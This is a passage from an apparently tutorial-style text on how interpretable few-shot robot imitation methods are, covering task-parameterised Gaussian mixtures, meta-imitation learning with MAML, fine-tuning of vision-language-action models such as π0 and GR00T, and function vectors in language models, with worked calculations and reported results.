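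If the bowl is 1.20 m along the counter and the gripper opens at 1.22 m, the gripper's position in the bowl's frame is 0.02 m. The frames are also called *task parameters*, and each state has a separate Gaussian in each frame.

In a new scene, the robot moves and rotates each frame's Gaussians to match the object's new position, then multiplies them together. The product of two Gaussians is proportional to another Gaussian. Its *precision* (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the two precisions, and its mean is the precision-weighted average of the two means.

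For example, suppose that one frame predicts that the arm should let go at 0.30 m with a variance of 0.01, and another predicts 0.50 m with a variance of 0.04. The precisions are 100 and 25. The combined variance is 1/125 = 0.008, and the combined mean is

$$\frac{100\times 0.30 + 25\times 0.50}{125} = 0.34\ \text{m}.$$

If the first object moves by 0.20 m, its prediction and the combined mean both become 0.50 m. The arm has moved by 0.16 m, 80% as far as the object, because the first frame has 80% of the total precision. In three dimensions, the same calculation uses matrices, so a frame can have high precision in height and low precision in the other directions.

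The combined variance doesn't depend on how far apart the two predictions are. If the first object moved by 2 m, its frame would predict 2.30 m while the other still predicted 0.50 m. The product would still be a narrow Gaussian, centred at 1.94 m with a variance of 0.008. To detect this kind of disagreement, an engineer could compare the predictions before multiplying them. Here they differ by 1.80 m, which is about eight times the standard deviation expected from their variances.

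Objects must move between demonstrations for this method to work. Suppose the worker leaves the blue bowl in the same place for both recordings. The points where the gripper opened then have the same variance measured from the bowl as from the counter, so the two frames get equal weight. If someone later moves the bowl 40 cm, the arm will aim 20 cm short and probably drop the apple on the counter.

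Moving the bowl slightly between recordings would largely fix this. If the two release points are 10 cm apart measured from the counter but 1 cm apart measured from the bowl, the bowl's frame has 100 times the precision of the counter's and gets about 99% of the weight. In *Learning Task-Parameterized Skills from Few Demonstrations*, Zhu, Gienger and Kober (2022) point out that arranging enough different situations is a burden in practice, and they add synthetic demonstrations to reduce it.

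### The Baxter experiment

Tanwani and colleagues tested the model on a Baxter robot, which had to pick up a glass plate with a suction lever, avoid an obstacle and place the plate on a cross. They guided the arm through the task eight times, with the plate starting in different positions and the obstacle a little higher each time. They trained the model on every other demonstration and tested it on the remaining four. Most of the test heights therefore fell between heights the model had seen in training, which is easier than handling heights outside that range.

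The model had seven states and two frames, one for the plate's starting position and one for the obstacle. Each of the 200 points in a demonstration had 16 numbers: three for position, four for orientation, one for the gripper, and the rates of change of all eight.

We can reproduce the size of the model from these figures. A Gaussian in 16 dimensions has 16 means and 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 separate covariance entries. There is one for each state in each frame, and the model also needs 49 transition probabilities, two duration numbers per state and seven starting probabilities:

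$$7\times 2\times(16+136) + 49 + 14 + 7 = 2198.$$

Most of these parameters are covariances, so Tanwani and colleagues also tried compressing them. *Factor analysis* replaces each covariance matrix with a few directions in which the 16 numbers vary together, plus separate noise for each number. With a single direction, each Gaussian needs 16 means, 16 numbers for the direction and 16 for the noise, so the model has 7 × 2 × 48 + 70 = 742 parameters. A *semi-tied* model gives all seven states the same 16 directions and lets each state scale them differently. Its total of 1,030 parameters is consistent with each frame having its own set of directions, shared across the states.

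| Model | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariances | 2,198 | 0.0140 ± 0.0085 |
| Factor analysis, seven directions | 2,086 | 0.0123 ± 0.0084 |
| Factor analysis, four directions | 1,414 | 0.0119 ± 0.0077 |
| Factor analysis, one direction | 742 | 0.0109 ± 0.0068 |
| Semi-tied | 1,030 | 0.0131 ± 0.0077 |
| Number of states chosen automatically (eight) | 1,352 | 0.0149 ± 0.0072 |

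I would conclude that compression did no obvious harm, but not that it helped. The smallest model has the lowest error, and within the factor-analysis family the error rises steadily with size, as we would expect if the larger models were overfitting. The full model's test error is also about five times its training error of 0.0026. But the difference between the best and worst models is only 0.004, smaller than any of the ± values, and there were only four test demonstrations.

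The size of these errors is also unclear, because the table gives mean squared errors in metres when they should be in square metres. The arm was typically about 12 cm from the human's path if 0.014 is in square metres, or 1.4 cm if it is in metres. Either way, the errors measure how closely the robot followed a person's movement, not how often the plate ended up on the cross.

### How much of the model a person can read

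A person can use the model to answer two of the questions about the bowl robot fairly directly, namely what task it inferred and which features drive its actions. Tanwani and colleagues report that the states line up with phases such as reach, grasp, move, place and return. If the grasping state's mean is just above the plate in the plate's frame, and its variance there is small, a person can see that the grasp is tied to the plate. The model has no input through which the plate's colour could affect the arm, so nobody needs to test for that.

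We can use the set-up to predict a mistake. The obstacle only moved up and down, and the cross apparently stayed where it was, so the robot always put the plate down at the same horizontal distance from the obstacle, but not from the plate's starting position. The placing state should therefore have a small horizontal variance in the obstacle's frame. If someone slid the obstacle 10 cm to the side, the robot would probably put the plate down nearly 10 cm from the cross. Tanwani and colleagues don't describe such a test, but they say the arm aligns itself with the second frame before placing the plate.

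An engineer who noticed this could correct it without new demonstrations. If the cross's position in the four recordings is known, the engineer could measure the same recordings from the cross and then remove the obstacle's frame from the placing state. An engineer working with a TecNet would have no obvious number to change.

Other parts of the model are less readable than they look. People name the phases after looking at the fitted states, and the five names above have to cover seven states. The boundaries may also depend on the initial clusters, because the fitting procedure only finds a local optimum, and a different start could divide the movement differently and fit about as well. By Lipton's criteria, a person can understand the parts but can't be sure that training would produce the same ones again.

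Covariances are harder to read than means. Most readers can understand that the gripper's height varies by 2 cm, but a correlation between the third orientation number and the gripper's speed is much harder to interpret. The semi-tied version compresses the model by using the same 16 directions in every state, but this doesn't make it easier to interpret, because each direction can mix position, orientation and speed. Tanwani and colleagues think of these directions as patterns of coordination that recur during the task, but such patterns may not have names in ordinary language.

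The variances are uncertain. Each state covers an average of about 114 recorded points, but neighbouring points in one demonstration are nearly identical, so there are effectively only four measurements of how demonstrations differ. With four independent measurements of a Gaussian quantity, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one. Weights depend on the square of the standard deviation, so a frame could easily get ten times the weight it should have because four demonstrations happened to agree.

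The frames are readable largely because a person chose them. Tanwani and colleagues assume that the user specifies the frames from prior knowledge of the task, and the robot then receives their positions. A TecNet, by contrast, has to find the bowl in raw pixels. The hidden semi-Markov model is therefore easier to interpret partly because people had solved more of the problem beforehand.

### Choosing the frames automatically

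Huang, Silvério and colleagues (2017) had already raised this problem in *Generalized Task-Parameterized Skill Learning*. They noted that human teachers often set the frames and that the method treats all frames as equally important, though some may be irrelevant to the task. Tanwani and colleagues named inferring task representations from video as future work.

The most direct later attempt is TAPAS-GMM, by von Hartz, Welschehold and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Imitation*. It first cuts each demonstration into skills at the moments when the arm nearly stops. A pretrained vision network then finds points on the objects that it can recognise again in other images, and each point becomes a candidate frame. For each skill, the method fits a few Gaussians in every candidate frame $f$ and computes a relevance score

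$$\omega(f) = \max_k \frac{\det(\Sigma_k^f)^{-1}}{\sum_c \det(\Sigma_k^c)^{-1}}.$$

For each frame, the determinant of the inverse covariance measures how tightly the demonstrations cluster. A frame's score is its largest share, at any moment, of the total across frames, and the method keeps every frame that scores above a threshold. In the one-dimensional example, the two frames have precisions of 100 and 25, so they would score 0.8 and 0.2.

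Selecting frames made a large difference in simulation. With five demonstrations, TAPAS-GMM hung cups on a rack in 75% of 200 trials. Without frame selection it succeeded in 3%, and selecting one set of frames for the whole task instead of one for each skill raised this only to 10%. On a single-object task, opening a drawer, the drop was smaller, from 90% to 62%. Von Hartz and colleagues found that the gripper's starting position stops being relevant once the gripper has lined up with the object, and does harm if the model still takes it into account. This suggests that an irrelevant frame makes the motion worse, since its Gaussian still influences where the arm goes.

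The method also worked on a real robot, with success rates between 92% and 100% on seven tasks, including making coffee and opening a cabinet. A standard task-parameterised model, without the selection or the division into skills, had success rates between 0% and 68%.

The selection produces a list of which objects matter in each skill, which is useful for understanding the robot. However, the score relies on the same variances as before, so coincidences can still distort it. In the Baxter task, the cross would probably score higher than the obstacle for the placing phase, because the obstacle's height varied. The score could not distinguish the cross from the robot's base, because neither moved. Von Hartz and colleagues accept that, for this reason, methods of this kind generalise poorly with fewer than a handful of demonstrations.

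The determinant can also give a low score to a frame that matters in only one direction. Suppose the release point varies by 10 cm in every direction in one frame. In a second frame, it varies by 1 cm in height and 50 cm in both horizontal directions. The second frame is a much better guide to height, but it scores only about 0.14, so a threshold of 0.2 would remove it.

A single demonstration gives no variance to compare, so *TReF-6* (Ding, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses the shape of the movement instead. A hand opening a door moves along an arc, and anything moving steadily around a circle accelerates towards its centre. The method searches for the point that the recorded accelerations are most consistently directed towards, which for a door should be near the hinge. It then gives GPT-4o an image with that point marked and prompts it to identify the visible feature the point belongs to.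 In a new scene, a segmentation model locates that feature, and the robot builds a new frame there.

The robot uses the resulting label to find the frame. If the label is "door handle" when it should be "hinge", a person can see the mistake and expect the arm to go wrong. On a real robot, TReF-6 opened cabinet doors and wiped tilted boards, succeeding in 66.7% of trials on each task. When the task was to hang an object on a coloured rod, most failures came from confusing the colours, for instance taking a red or blue rod for a purple one. The robot can therefore find the wrong thing even when the label is correct. TReF-6 also infers only one frame, whereas the Baxter task needed at least two.

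### One Gaussian for every moment

The few broad states that make these models easy to describe can also limit what the models can do. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Discrete-Time Gaussian Process Mixtures for Robot Policy Learning* (von Hartz, Röfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that TAPAS-GMM never opened a microwave door in 200 simulated trials. A handful of Gaussians joined by roughly straight movements could not reproduce the arc of the door.

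Their replacement, MiDiGaP, keeps the frames and the multiplication but drops the hidden states. It resamples the demonstrations to a common length and fits a separate Gaussian to each time step, with 20 steps per second. It opened the microwave in 99% of trials. Across five tasks with tightly constrained movements, its success rate averaged 95% with five demonstrations, compared with 19% for TAPAS-GMM and 48% for Diffusion Policy, a neural network trained on 100 demonstrations.

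A ten-second task now has 200 Gaussians per frame, too many to read one at a time. Plotted together, they form a tube around the path that is wide where the demonstrations differed and narrow where they were similar. By default the model also ignores correlations between dimensions, which removes the covariance entries that were hardest to interpret. This is some evidence that better performance doesn't require less readable parts. The paper labels its own method "interpretable" in a comparison table, but that doesn't show whether people can predict what the robot will do.

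MiDiGaP also uses the variance to correct the robot's movements. In one set of tests, von Hartz and colleagues put obstacles in the robot's way, or moved objects so that some ways of doing the task were out of reach. The path bent around an obstacle where the tube was wide. Where it was narrow, such as while pulling a drawer handle, the robot switched to another way of doing the task. The average success rate rose from 57% to 98% with no new demonstrations.

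The model treats variation among the demonstrations as the variation the task allows, so if the demonstrations are too similar, it allows too little. Von Hartz and colleagues transferred policies from one robot arm to a less flexible one and compared them with policies trained on the second arm's own demonstrations. On turning a tap, the transferred policy succeeded in 71% of trials and the native one in 29%. They attribute such results partly to the second arm's demonstrations being too similar to each other. The native policy did better at stacking wine bottles, with 100% against 65%, so transferred policies are not always better.

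By looking inside the model, the researchers also found variation in the data that they had missed. In another tap-turning task, they expected two approaches, one for each valve, but grouping the demonstrations automatically revealed four, two for each valve. The program that generated the demonstrations had also been turning the valves in either direction. A neural network might have learned all of these variations without anyone noticing.

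By 2026, researchers were using both automatically selected and fixed frames. *One Hand Watches The Other* (2026) combines MiDiGaP with the frame selection from TAPAS-GMM to control two arms in changing scenes. In *Learning Varying Physical Therapist-Patient Interactions for Robot-mediated Upper Limb Task-Specific Training* (2026), a rehabilitation robot learns the forces a therapist applies to a patient's arm. It uses a fixed number of frames, one for each point the movement must pass through, such as its start and end. That seems reasonable when the exercise already defines those points.

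*VIDP* (2026) objects instead that task-parameterised mixtures cannot reliably separate nearby movements in opposite directions. For example, an arm that carries an apple to the bowl and returns empty along the same path passes through the same positions twice. The Baxter model should have less trouble with this because its 16 numbers include velocity and its states follow an order.

*SparTa* (Röfer, Heppert and Valada, 2026) models the objects rather than the arm's path. From a handful of demonstrations, it builds a series of graphs that describe how the objects relate to each other in each phase, and estimates where they should end up. For the kitchen robot, such a model would describe the apple's final position relative to the bowl and leave the movement to be worked out later. The worker could check that goal without knowing about Gaussians in the arm's coordinates, though the system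 still relies on pretrained visual features to match objects between demonstrations.

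## Meta-imitation learning, which adapts the network's weights

In meta-imitation learning, a demonstration changes the weights of the network that controls the robot. One demonstration can be enough because earlier training has found starting weights from which a small change improves performance a lot. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the underlying method, known as MAML. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model that learns by gradient descent, whether the model classifies photographs or moves a robot arm.

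### One step on one demonstration

MAML has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop is the fine-tuning step introduced earlier, $\theta'_T = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, S_T)$, with a single demonstration as the support set and squared error as the loss.

Suppose a policy computes its action as $a = wx$, where $x$ is the observation and the single weight $w$ is 0.5. The demonstrator responded to $x = 2$ with $a = 3$, but the policy predicts 1.0, so the gradient of the squared error is $2(wx - a)x = 2\times(1-3)\times 2 = -8$. A step size of 0.05 raises the weight to $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$ and the prediction to 1.8.

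The outer loop solves the general meta-learning problem from before, with this step as the adaptation procedure:

$$\min_\theta \sum_T \mathcal{L}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, S_T),\; Q_T\big).$$

In meta-imitation learning, $S_T$ is one demonstration of a task and $Q_T$ is another demonstration of the same task.

In the one-weight example, each step closes 40% of the gap between $w$ and the ideal weight for the task. If the training tasks have ideal weights of 0.5 and 1.5, and the observations are similar, the best starting weight is 1.0. From there, the same demonstration would move the weight to 1.2 and the prediction to 2.4, much closer to the target of 3. In a deep network, the outer loop can also change the features that the later layers use. Finn, Abbeel and Levine describe the aim as making the loss sensitive to the weights, so that small changes to them produce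 large improvements.

The single weight is easy to interpret, because going from 0.5 to 0.9 means that the arm responds 80% more strongly to what it observes. Two weights would also be easy to interpret if the policy had one input that equals 1 when the target is blue and another that equals 1 when it is on the left. If the blue bowl was on the left in both of the worker's recordings, the two weights would get the same gradient and change by the same amount. Comparing the old and new weights would show that the demonstrations had strengthened the policy's responses to colour and position equally.

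We learn very little from doing the same subtraction on a whole network. Its inputs are pixels, so no weight corresponds to "blue" or "left". The network that Finn and colleagues used on a real robot had about 147,000 weights in its four trainable convolutional layers, based on the layer sizes they list. Each weight's effect also depends on the layers after it, which the same demonstration has changed too. An engineer could list every difference and still not know which bowl the arm will go to.

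### Placing objects with a PR2

Finn and colleagues tested meta-imitation learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. One arm held an object and had to put it into a particular cup, plate or bowl while ignoring two other containers. For training, people used a virtual-reality controller to record 1,293 demonstrations with roughly 100 objects. For each new task, the robot received one demonstration with unfamiliar objects, and its network adapted with five gradient steps instead of one. The robot then had to find the same container in a new position. The researchers programmed the gripper to open at the end, so the network only had to move the arm to the right place.

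Meta-imitation learning succeeded in 90% of trials over 18 new tasks. Two other networks, which kept their weights fixed and took the demonstration or its last frame as an extra input, succeeded in 25%, slightly worse than choosing one of the three containers at random. Finn and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, since earlier work with one of these designs had used at least 10,000 demonstrations. The comparison therefore shows that MAML needed less data, but it doesn't rule out that networks with fixed weights could do the task.

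When the robot had only a video of the demonstration, without recorded actions, the inner loop had nothing to compare the policy's actions with. Finn and colleagues solved this by letting the outer loop learn the inner loss as well. If $y_t$ is the activity of the last hidden layer at time $t$, the loss is

$$\sum_t \lVert W y_t + b\rVert^2,$$

where the outer loop trains $W$ and $b$ so that reducing this quantity leads to the right behaviour. This makes the adaptation even harder to interpret. With recorded actions, we at least know that the step brings the policy closer to what the demonstrator did. With video alone, the step reduces a number that has no meaning outside the network.

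The robot's network did have one output that a person could read, a prediction of the target container's position. Finn and colleagues trained the network to make this prediction from the first camera image, and fed the prediction into the later layers. After showing the arm the blue bowl, an engineer could mark the predicted position on a new image and see which bowl the prediction pointed to before the arm moved. The mark wouldn't explain why the network selected that bowl, and the later layers might not use the prediction. Finn and colleagues describe the prediction as an aid to training and don't report using it as a check.

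### Which layers the step changes

One way to narrow down what the demonstration changed is to freeze parts of the network and see whether it still learns the task. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* with image classifiers trained by MAML. They wanted to know whether the inner loop substantially changes the network's features or whether the starting weights already provide features that suit new tasks.

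Each task was to sort photographs into five new categories after seeing one or five labelled examples of each. The network had four convolutional layers, called the *body*, and a final layer, called the *head*. When the inner loop could change all the layers, accuracy was 46.9% with one example per category and 63.1% with five. When Raghu and colleagues froze the body and let only the head adapt, accuracy was 46.3% and 61.0%.

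Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation, using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds combinations of neurons in two layers that vary together and scores the layers' similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head scored below 0.5. They then trained a simpler version of MAML, called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), that adapts only the head even during training. It did about as well as MAML on the photographs and at least as well on three simulated control tasks. They could also remove the head after training and label each new photograph by its similarity to the examples. This scored 48.0% with one example and 62.2% with five.

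If robot policies work like this, an engineer could ignore most of the network when working out what a demonstration changed. But they would still have to find out what the reused features represent, because a freezing test would not distinguish a network that reuses a feature for "blue" from one that reuses a feature for "left".

There is also good reason to doubt that the result carries over to imitation. In these classification tasks, the head has to change because the categories have no fixed order. The first output might mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. Each of a robot's outputs, such as the speed of a particular joint, means the same thing in every task, so the head doesn't have to change for that reason. The three control tasks are closer to robotics, but they used rewards instead of demonstrations, and none involved finding an object in a camera image.

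For the simulated pushing task, Finn and colleagues gave the network two heads, one for computing the inner loss and one for choosing actions. The demonstration never updates the head that chooses actions, so everything the robot learns from it must be in the earlier layers. Adaptation therefore could not have worked the way it does in ANIL. The two-head network succeeded in 85.81% of trials with one demonstration, compared with 80.63% for the single-head version.

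Some of that learning may be stored in a small vector. Finn and colleagues added this vector of 20 numbers to a hidden layer in the pushing and placing networks, and the inner loop adjusts it along with the other weights. The vector doesn't depend on the camera image, so it affects every later action in the same way, much like the sentence in a TecNet. An engineer could test its importance by resetting all the other weights to their starting values and checking whether the robot still pushed the right object. Finn and colleagues report that the vector made training more stable and effective, but they don't report how much of the task it stores.

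Even for image classifiers, feature reuse may not be the best strategy when new tasks differ a lot from the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites a variant called BOIL, which adapts the body and keeps the head fixed. BOIL beat MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset.

### Fine-tuning vision-language-action models

Engineers who adapt vision-language-action models usually keep something like the inner loop and drop the outer one. They take a model pretrained on large robot datasets and fine-tune it on new demonstrations for hundreds or thousands of steps. How well this works with few demonstrations depends heavily on the pretraining. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned six such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Two of them, π0 and π0.5, have the same architecture but different pretraining.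 With 50 demonstrations spread over ten short tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 94.2% of trials and π0 in 63.0%. With all 432 demonstrations, both succeeded in about 97%.

Chand and Villa Floran also ran a modern version of the freezing test. These models combine a vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction, with an action head that produces movements. The researchers froze the vision-language model, trained only the action head on the full datasets, and compared the result with fine-tuning everything. The GR00T models in the table come from NVIDIA. The success rates, in percent, were:

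| Model | Short tasks, all weights | Short tasks, action head only | Long tasks, all weights | Long tasks, action head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 97.7 | 74.8 | 85.0 | 29.5 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 74.0 | 98.0 | 47.2 |
| GR00T N1 | 84.2 | 76.5 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 91.0 |

The three newer GR00T models behave like Raghu and colleagues' classifiers, but the π models don't. Freezing hurt π0.5 even more when it had few demonstrations. With 25 demonstrations for the ten short tasks, freezing lowered its success rate from 75.0% to 29.2%, and on the long tasks from 63.5% to 5.2%. Chand and Villa Floran give no such figures for GR00T.

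Chand and Villa Floran's explanation is that GR00T's developers kept the vision-language model largely frozen during pretraining, so the action head learned to work with fixed features, while the developers of the π models trained both parts together. This seems plausible, but Chand and Villa Floran call their evidence correlational because the two families also differ in data, architecture and size.

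Feature reuse therefore seems to depend on how the developers trained the model, so we can't assume it occurs whenever a robot learns from a few examples. Even when it occurs, it narrows the search less than it did for a small classifier. The action heads of the three newer GR00T models have between 1.07 and 1.62 billion weights, so knowing that the worker's demonstrations changed only the action head still leaves more than a billion weights to search.

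### Tuning 20 attention heads out of 144

Robotic Steering, from *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, makes a narrower selection, choosing among the attention heads of π0 and π0.5, which have 18 layers with eight heads each. For every moment in a demonstration, it records each head's activity and finds the moments in the other demonstrations where that head's activity was most similar. It averages the actions at those moments and measures how far the average is from the true action. It then tunes the 20 heads with the smallest errors.

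The researchers compared this with full-head LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that learns small additions to the existing weight matrices for all the heads. A real arm learned each of five tasks from 20 demonstrations and then attempted it 40 times. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | π0, LoRA | π0, Robotic Steering | π0.5, LoRA | π0.5, Robotic Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a marker in a mug | 75 | 80 | 62.5 | 72.5 |
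| Press a button hard | 45 | 75 | 90 | 85 |
| Pick up a cube | 75 | 90 | 70 | 77.5 |
| Place a cube in a bowl | 60 | 85 | 65 | 80 |
| Push a cup to a bowl | 10 | 17.5 | 20 | 27.5 |

Robotic Steering did better in nine of the ten comparisons while training 96% fewer parameters. Each cell had 40 trials, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is fairly convincing.

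The paper also presents the list of selected heads as making the method more interpretable, since people can see which heads it uses for each task. But when the researchers tuned only the selected heads' queries (the part of a head that determines what it looks for), the arm placed the marker in 10% of trials, no better than before fine-tuning. Success rose to 80% when they also tuned the feed-forward layers, which process the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Much of what the robot learned may therefore be outside the listed heads.

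The list also varies with the demonstrations. The researchers selected heads for the marker task from five different sets of recordings, and any two lists shared between 54% and 82% of their heads. Two random lists of 20 would share about 14%, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. However, the lists for two different tasks, placing the marker in the mug and placing the cube in the bowl, shared 74%, which is within the range for a single task. It would therefore be hard to tell from the lists alone whether the task or the recordings had changed.

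The researchers also used the heads' activity to classify which task the robot was doing. Classification was 86.75% accurate with the best 20 heads, 82.5% with a random 20, and 81.25% with the worst 20. The researchers concluded that information about the task is spread across most of the heads. The choice of heads still matters for fine-tuning. When the researchers selected the heads whose disruption most damaged the model's predictions, the arm placed the marker in only 15% of trials. That result is a little surprising, because disrupting a head is an intervention and should be better evidence of what the head does. One possible reason is that the untuned model could barely do the task and relied on the wrong heads.

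We also can't tell from a head's score whether the head responds to colour or position, so we still have to change the scene to learn which features affect the arm's movements. In one such test, the researchers changed the colour of the mug and the shape of the marker. π0.5's success rate fell from 72.5% to 37.5% with Robotic Steering and from 62.5% to 22.5% with LoRA. The robot evidently relied on the appearance of at least one object, but we can't tell which because both changed at once.

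### What survives fine-tuning

Other studies compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning, or across different fine-tuned versions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to describe some of the changed weights in words. A feed-forward layer produces a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and each vector makes certain words in the model's vocabulary more likely. Some vision-language-action models also represent robot movements as vocabulary items, called *action tokens*, so researchers can list the words and movements that each vector promotes.

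Häon and colleagues applied this to π0-FAST, a version of π0 that uses action tokens, before and after fine-tuning on DROID, a large set of robot demonstrations. Nearly all of the most significant changes involved action tokens, while common words from the DROID instructions became only 1.2 times as frequent. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly changed which movements the model favours, not its vocabulary of ordinary words. However, DROID is far larger than any set of demonstrations a kitchen worker would record.

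*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two versions of the model OpenVLA, fine-tuned on the same tasks but with different ways of producing actions. Their activity was almost identical in the first 15 layers (a cosine similarity above 0.999) and diverged in the final third. Near the end of the network, versions with the same kind of output but different training tasks were much more alike, with a similarity of at least 0.973. The paper concludes that fine-tuning leaves the early and middle layers intact. But both versions were fine-tuned, so the comparison would miss any change they shared.

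Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, did find a change in the middle of a network. They fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO, with 50 demonstrations per task, and saved a copy of the model every 5,000 steps. For each copy, they trained a probe to match the activity in layer 10 of 18 to the instruction the robot was following, then tested the probe on tasks that were not used to train it. The probe's accuracy was 62.74% before fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped sharply at first, partly recovered, and fell again towards the end.

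Meanwhile, the robot kept getting better at the tasks in the training set. On altered versions of the tasks, its success rose and then fell, much like the probe's accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.943 across six copies, so the rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours. Six copies from one training run are weak evidence of a causal link. Xu and colleagues strengthened the case by adding a loss that keeps this layer's activity aligned with the instruction, after which π0 improved on every kind of alteration they tested. The extra loss might also have helped in some other way.

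These results are compatible with Häon and colleagues' findings. After fine-tuning, the fixed vectors may still promote the same words, but the network may activate those vectors that match the current instruction less.

A vision-language-action model lets the worker try to correct the robot by changing its instruction, which meta-imitation learning did not. After fine-tuning the arm on the blue bowl, for example, the worker could change the instruction to "green bowl" without recording anything new. This works only if the model's actions still depend on the instruction, and success with the blue bowl does not show that they do.

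*Mechanistic Finetuning* includes a test of this kind. After training π0.5 only to place the marker in the mug, the researchers told it to pick up the mug. It succeeded in 65% of trials with Robotic Steering and 42.5% with LoRA. When they trained it on the marker and cube tasks, the rates fell to at most 20% with Robotic Steering and 0% with LoRA. They don't report how well the original model picked up mugs, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from fine-tuning. To find out, the worker would need to try "green bowl" before and after fine-tuning on the blue one.

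## Language models that follow examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task in context, using the examples in its prompt as the support set, without any change to its weights. For instance, given "hot → cold, tall → short, wet →", a large model will usually continue with "dry". Some robots now use demonstrations in a similar way, but the mechanism is easier to follow in text. We can read exactly which examples the model received, but it is much harder to tell what task the model inferred from them.

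### How attention carries the examples

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It computes a vector for every token, and each layer adds something to that vector. The prediction comes from the last token, whose vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j},$$

where $m_\ell$ comes from a feed-forward network and $a_{\ell j}$ from attention head $j$. The feed-forward network processes one token's vector at a time. Anything the last vector contains about the examples must therefore have arrived through an attention head.

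Each head computes a *query* $q$ from the last token's vector, and a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$ from the vector of every token $i$ in the prompt. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head's output is a linear function of

$$\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_n e^{q\cdot k_n}}.$$

Suppose that, at the final arrow in our prompt, $q\cdot k_i$ is 2 for "cold", 2 for "short", 0 for "wet" and very low for everything else. The exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The head therefore adds a mixture of the values from "cold" and "short" to the last vector. Earlier layers may have combined "cold" with "hot", so its value can represent something like "the opposite of the previous word". Later layers can apply that relation to "wet".

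An *induction head* is simpler. It attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. If a text has mentioned "Baxter robot" once, the head makes "robot" more likely after the next "Baxter". In our prompt, the current token is an arrow. The tokens after the earlier arrows are "cold" and "short", and copying either one would give the wrong answer.

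### Adding a task to a prompt that has no examples

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that convey which task the examples demonstrate. They took many prompts for one task, kept those the model answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers within the prompts, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. If the prompt ended with "wet" and the probability of "dry" rose from 0.10 to 0.25, that head would score 0.15.

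GPT-J, one of their models, has 448 attention heads. Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the highest scores across all tasks and added up their average outputs for one task, which gave a single vector, the *function vector*. To test it, they gave the model a word with no examples, such as "wet →", and added the antonym vector to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the network. They also tried this on shuffled prompts. The accuracies, in percent, are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French:

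| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The test used only words that the model got right with ten proper examples. The figures therefore measure how much of that ability the vector restores, and they are higher than the model's accuracy with the vector would be on all words.

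This is stronger evidence than a correlation. A probe could distinguish antonym prompts from capital-city prompts just because one set contains adjectives and the other contains countries. In the test without examples, the prompt was identical in both runs and only the added vector differed, so the vector must have caused the change. Any large disturbance might still have done the same. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) checked this in Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google. Adding the function vector for an ABA pattern raised accuracy without examples from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.5%. The researchers multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, having found that the improvement levelled off there.

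A function vector plays much the same role as the sentence in a TecNet and is nearly as hard to read. Todd and colleagues translated each vector into the words it makes most likely. The capital-city vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", which would help a person guess the task. The antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart" and "wrong", and the French vector gave nonsense. A new antonym vector, built to match only the top 100 words, had an accuracy of 4.8%, against the original's 48.2%, so most of what makes the vector work is evidently not in the words a person would read.

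The vectors can also contain more than the examples seem to show. Although all the French examples were single words, GPT-J with the resulting vector sometimes gave the French word and then went on to translate the rest of the English sentence.

Some tasks can be combined by adding and subtracting their vectors, much as Devin and colleagues added task vectors. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last word in a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country in a list, and subtracted the one for copying the first word. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital in 60% of cases, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples. The same arithmetic for French translation gave 6%, compared with 45% from examples. An engineer could therefore sometimes change the task without writing new examples, but would have to test each combination.

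### Copying heads and function-vector heads

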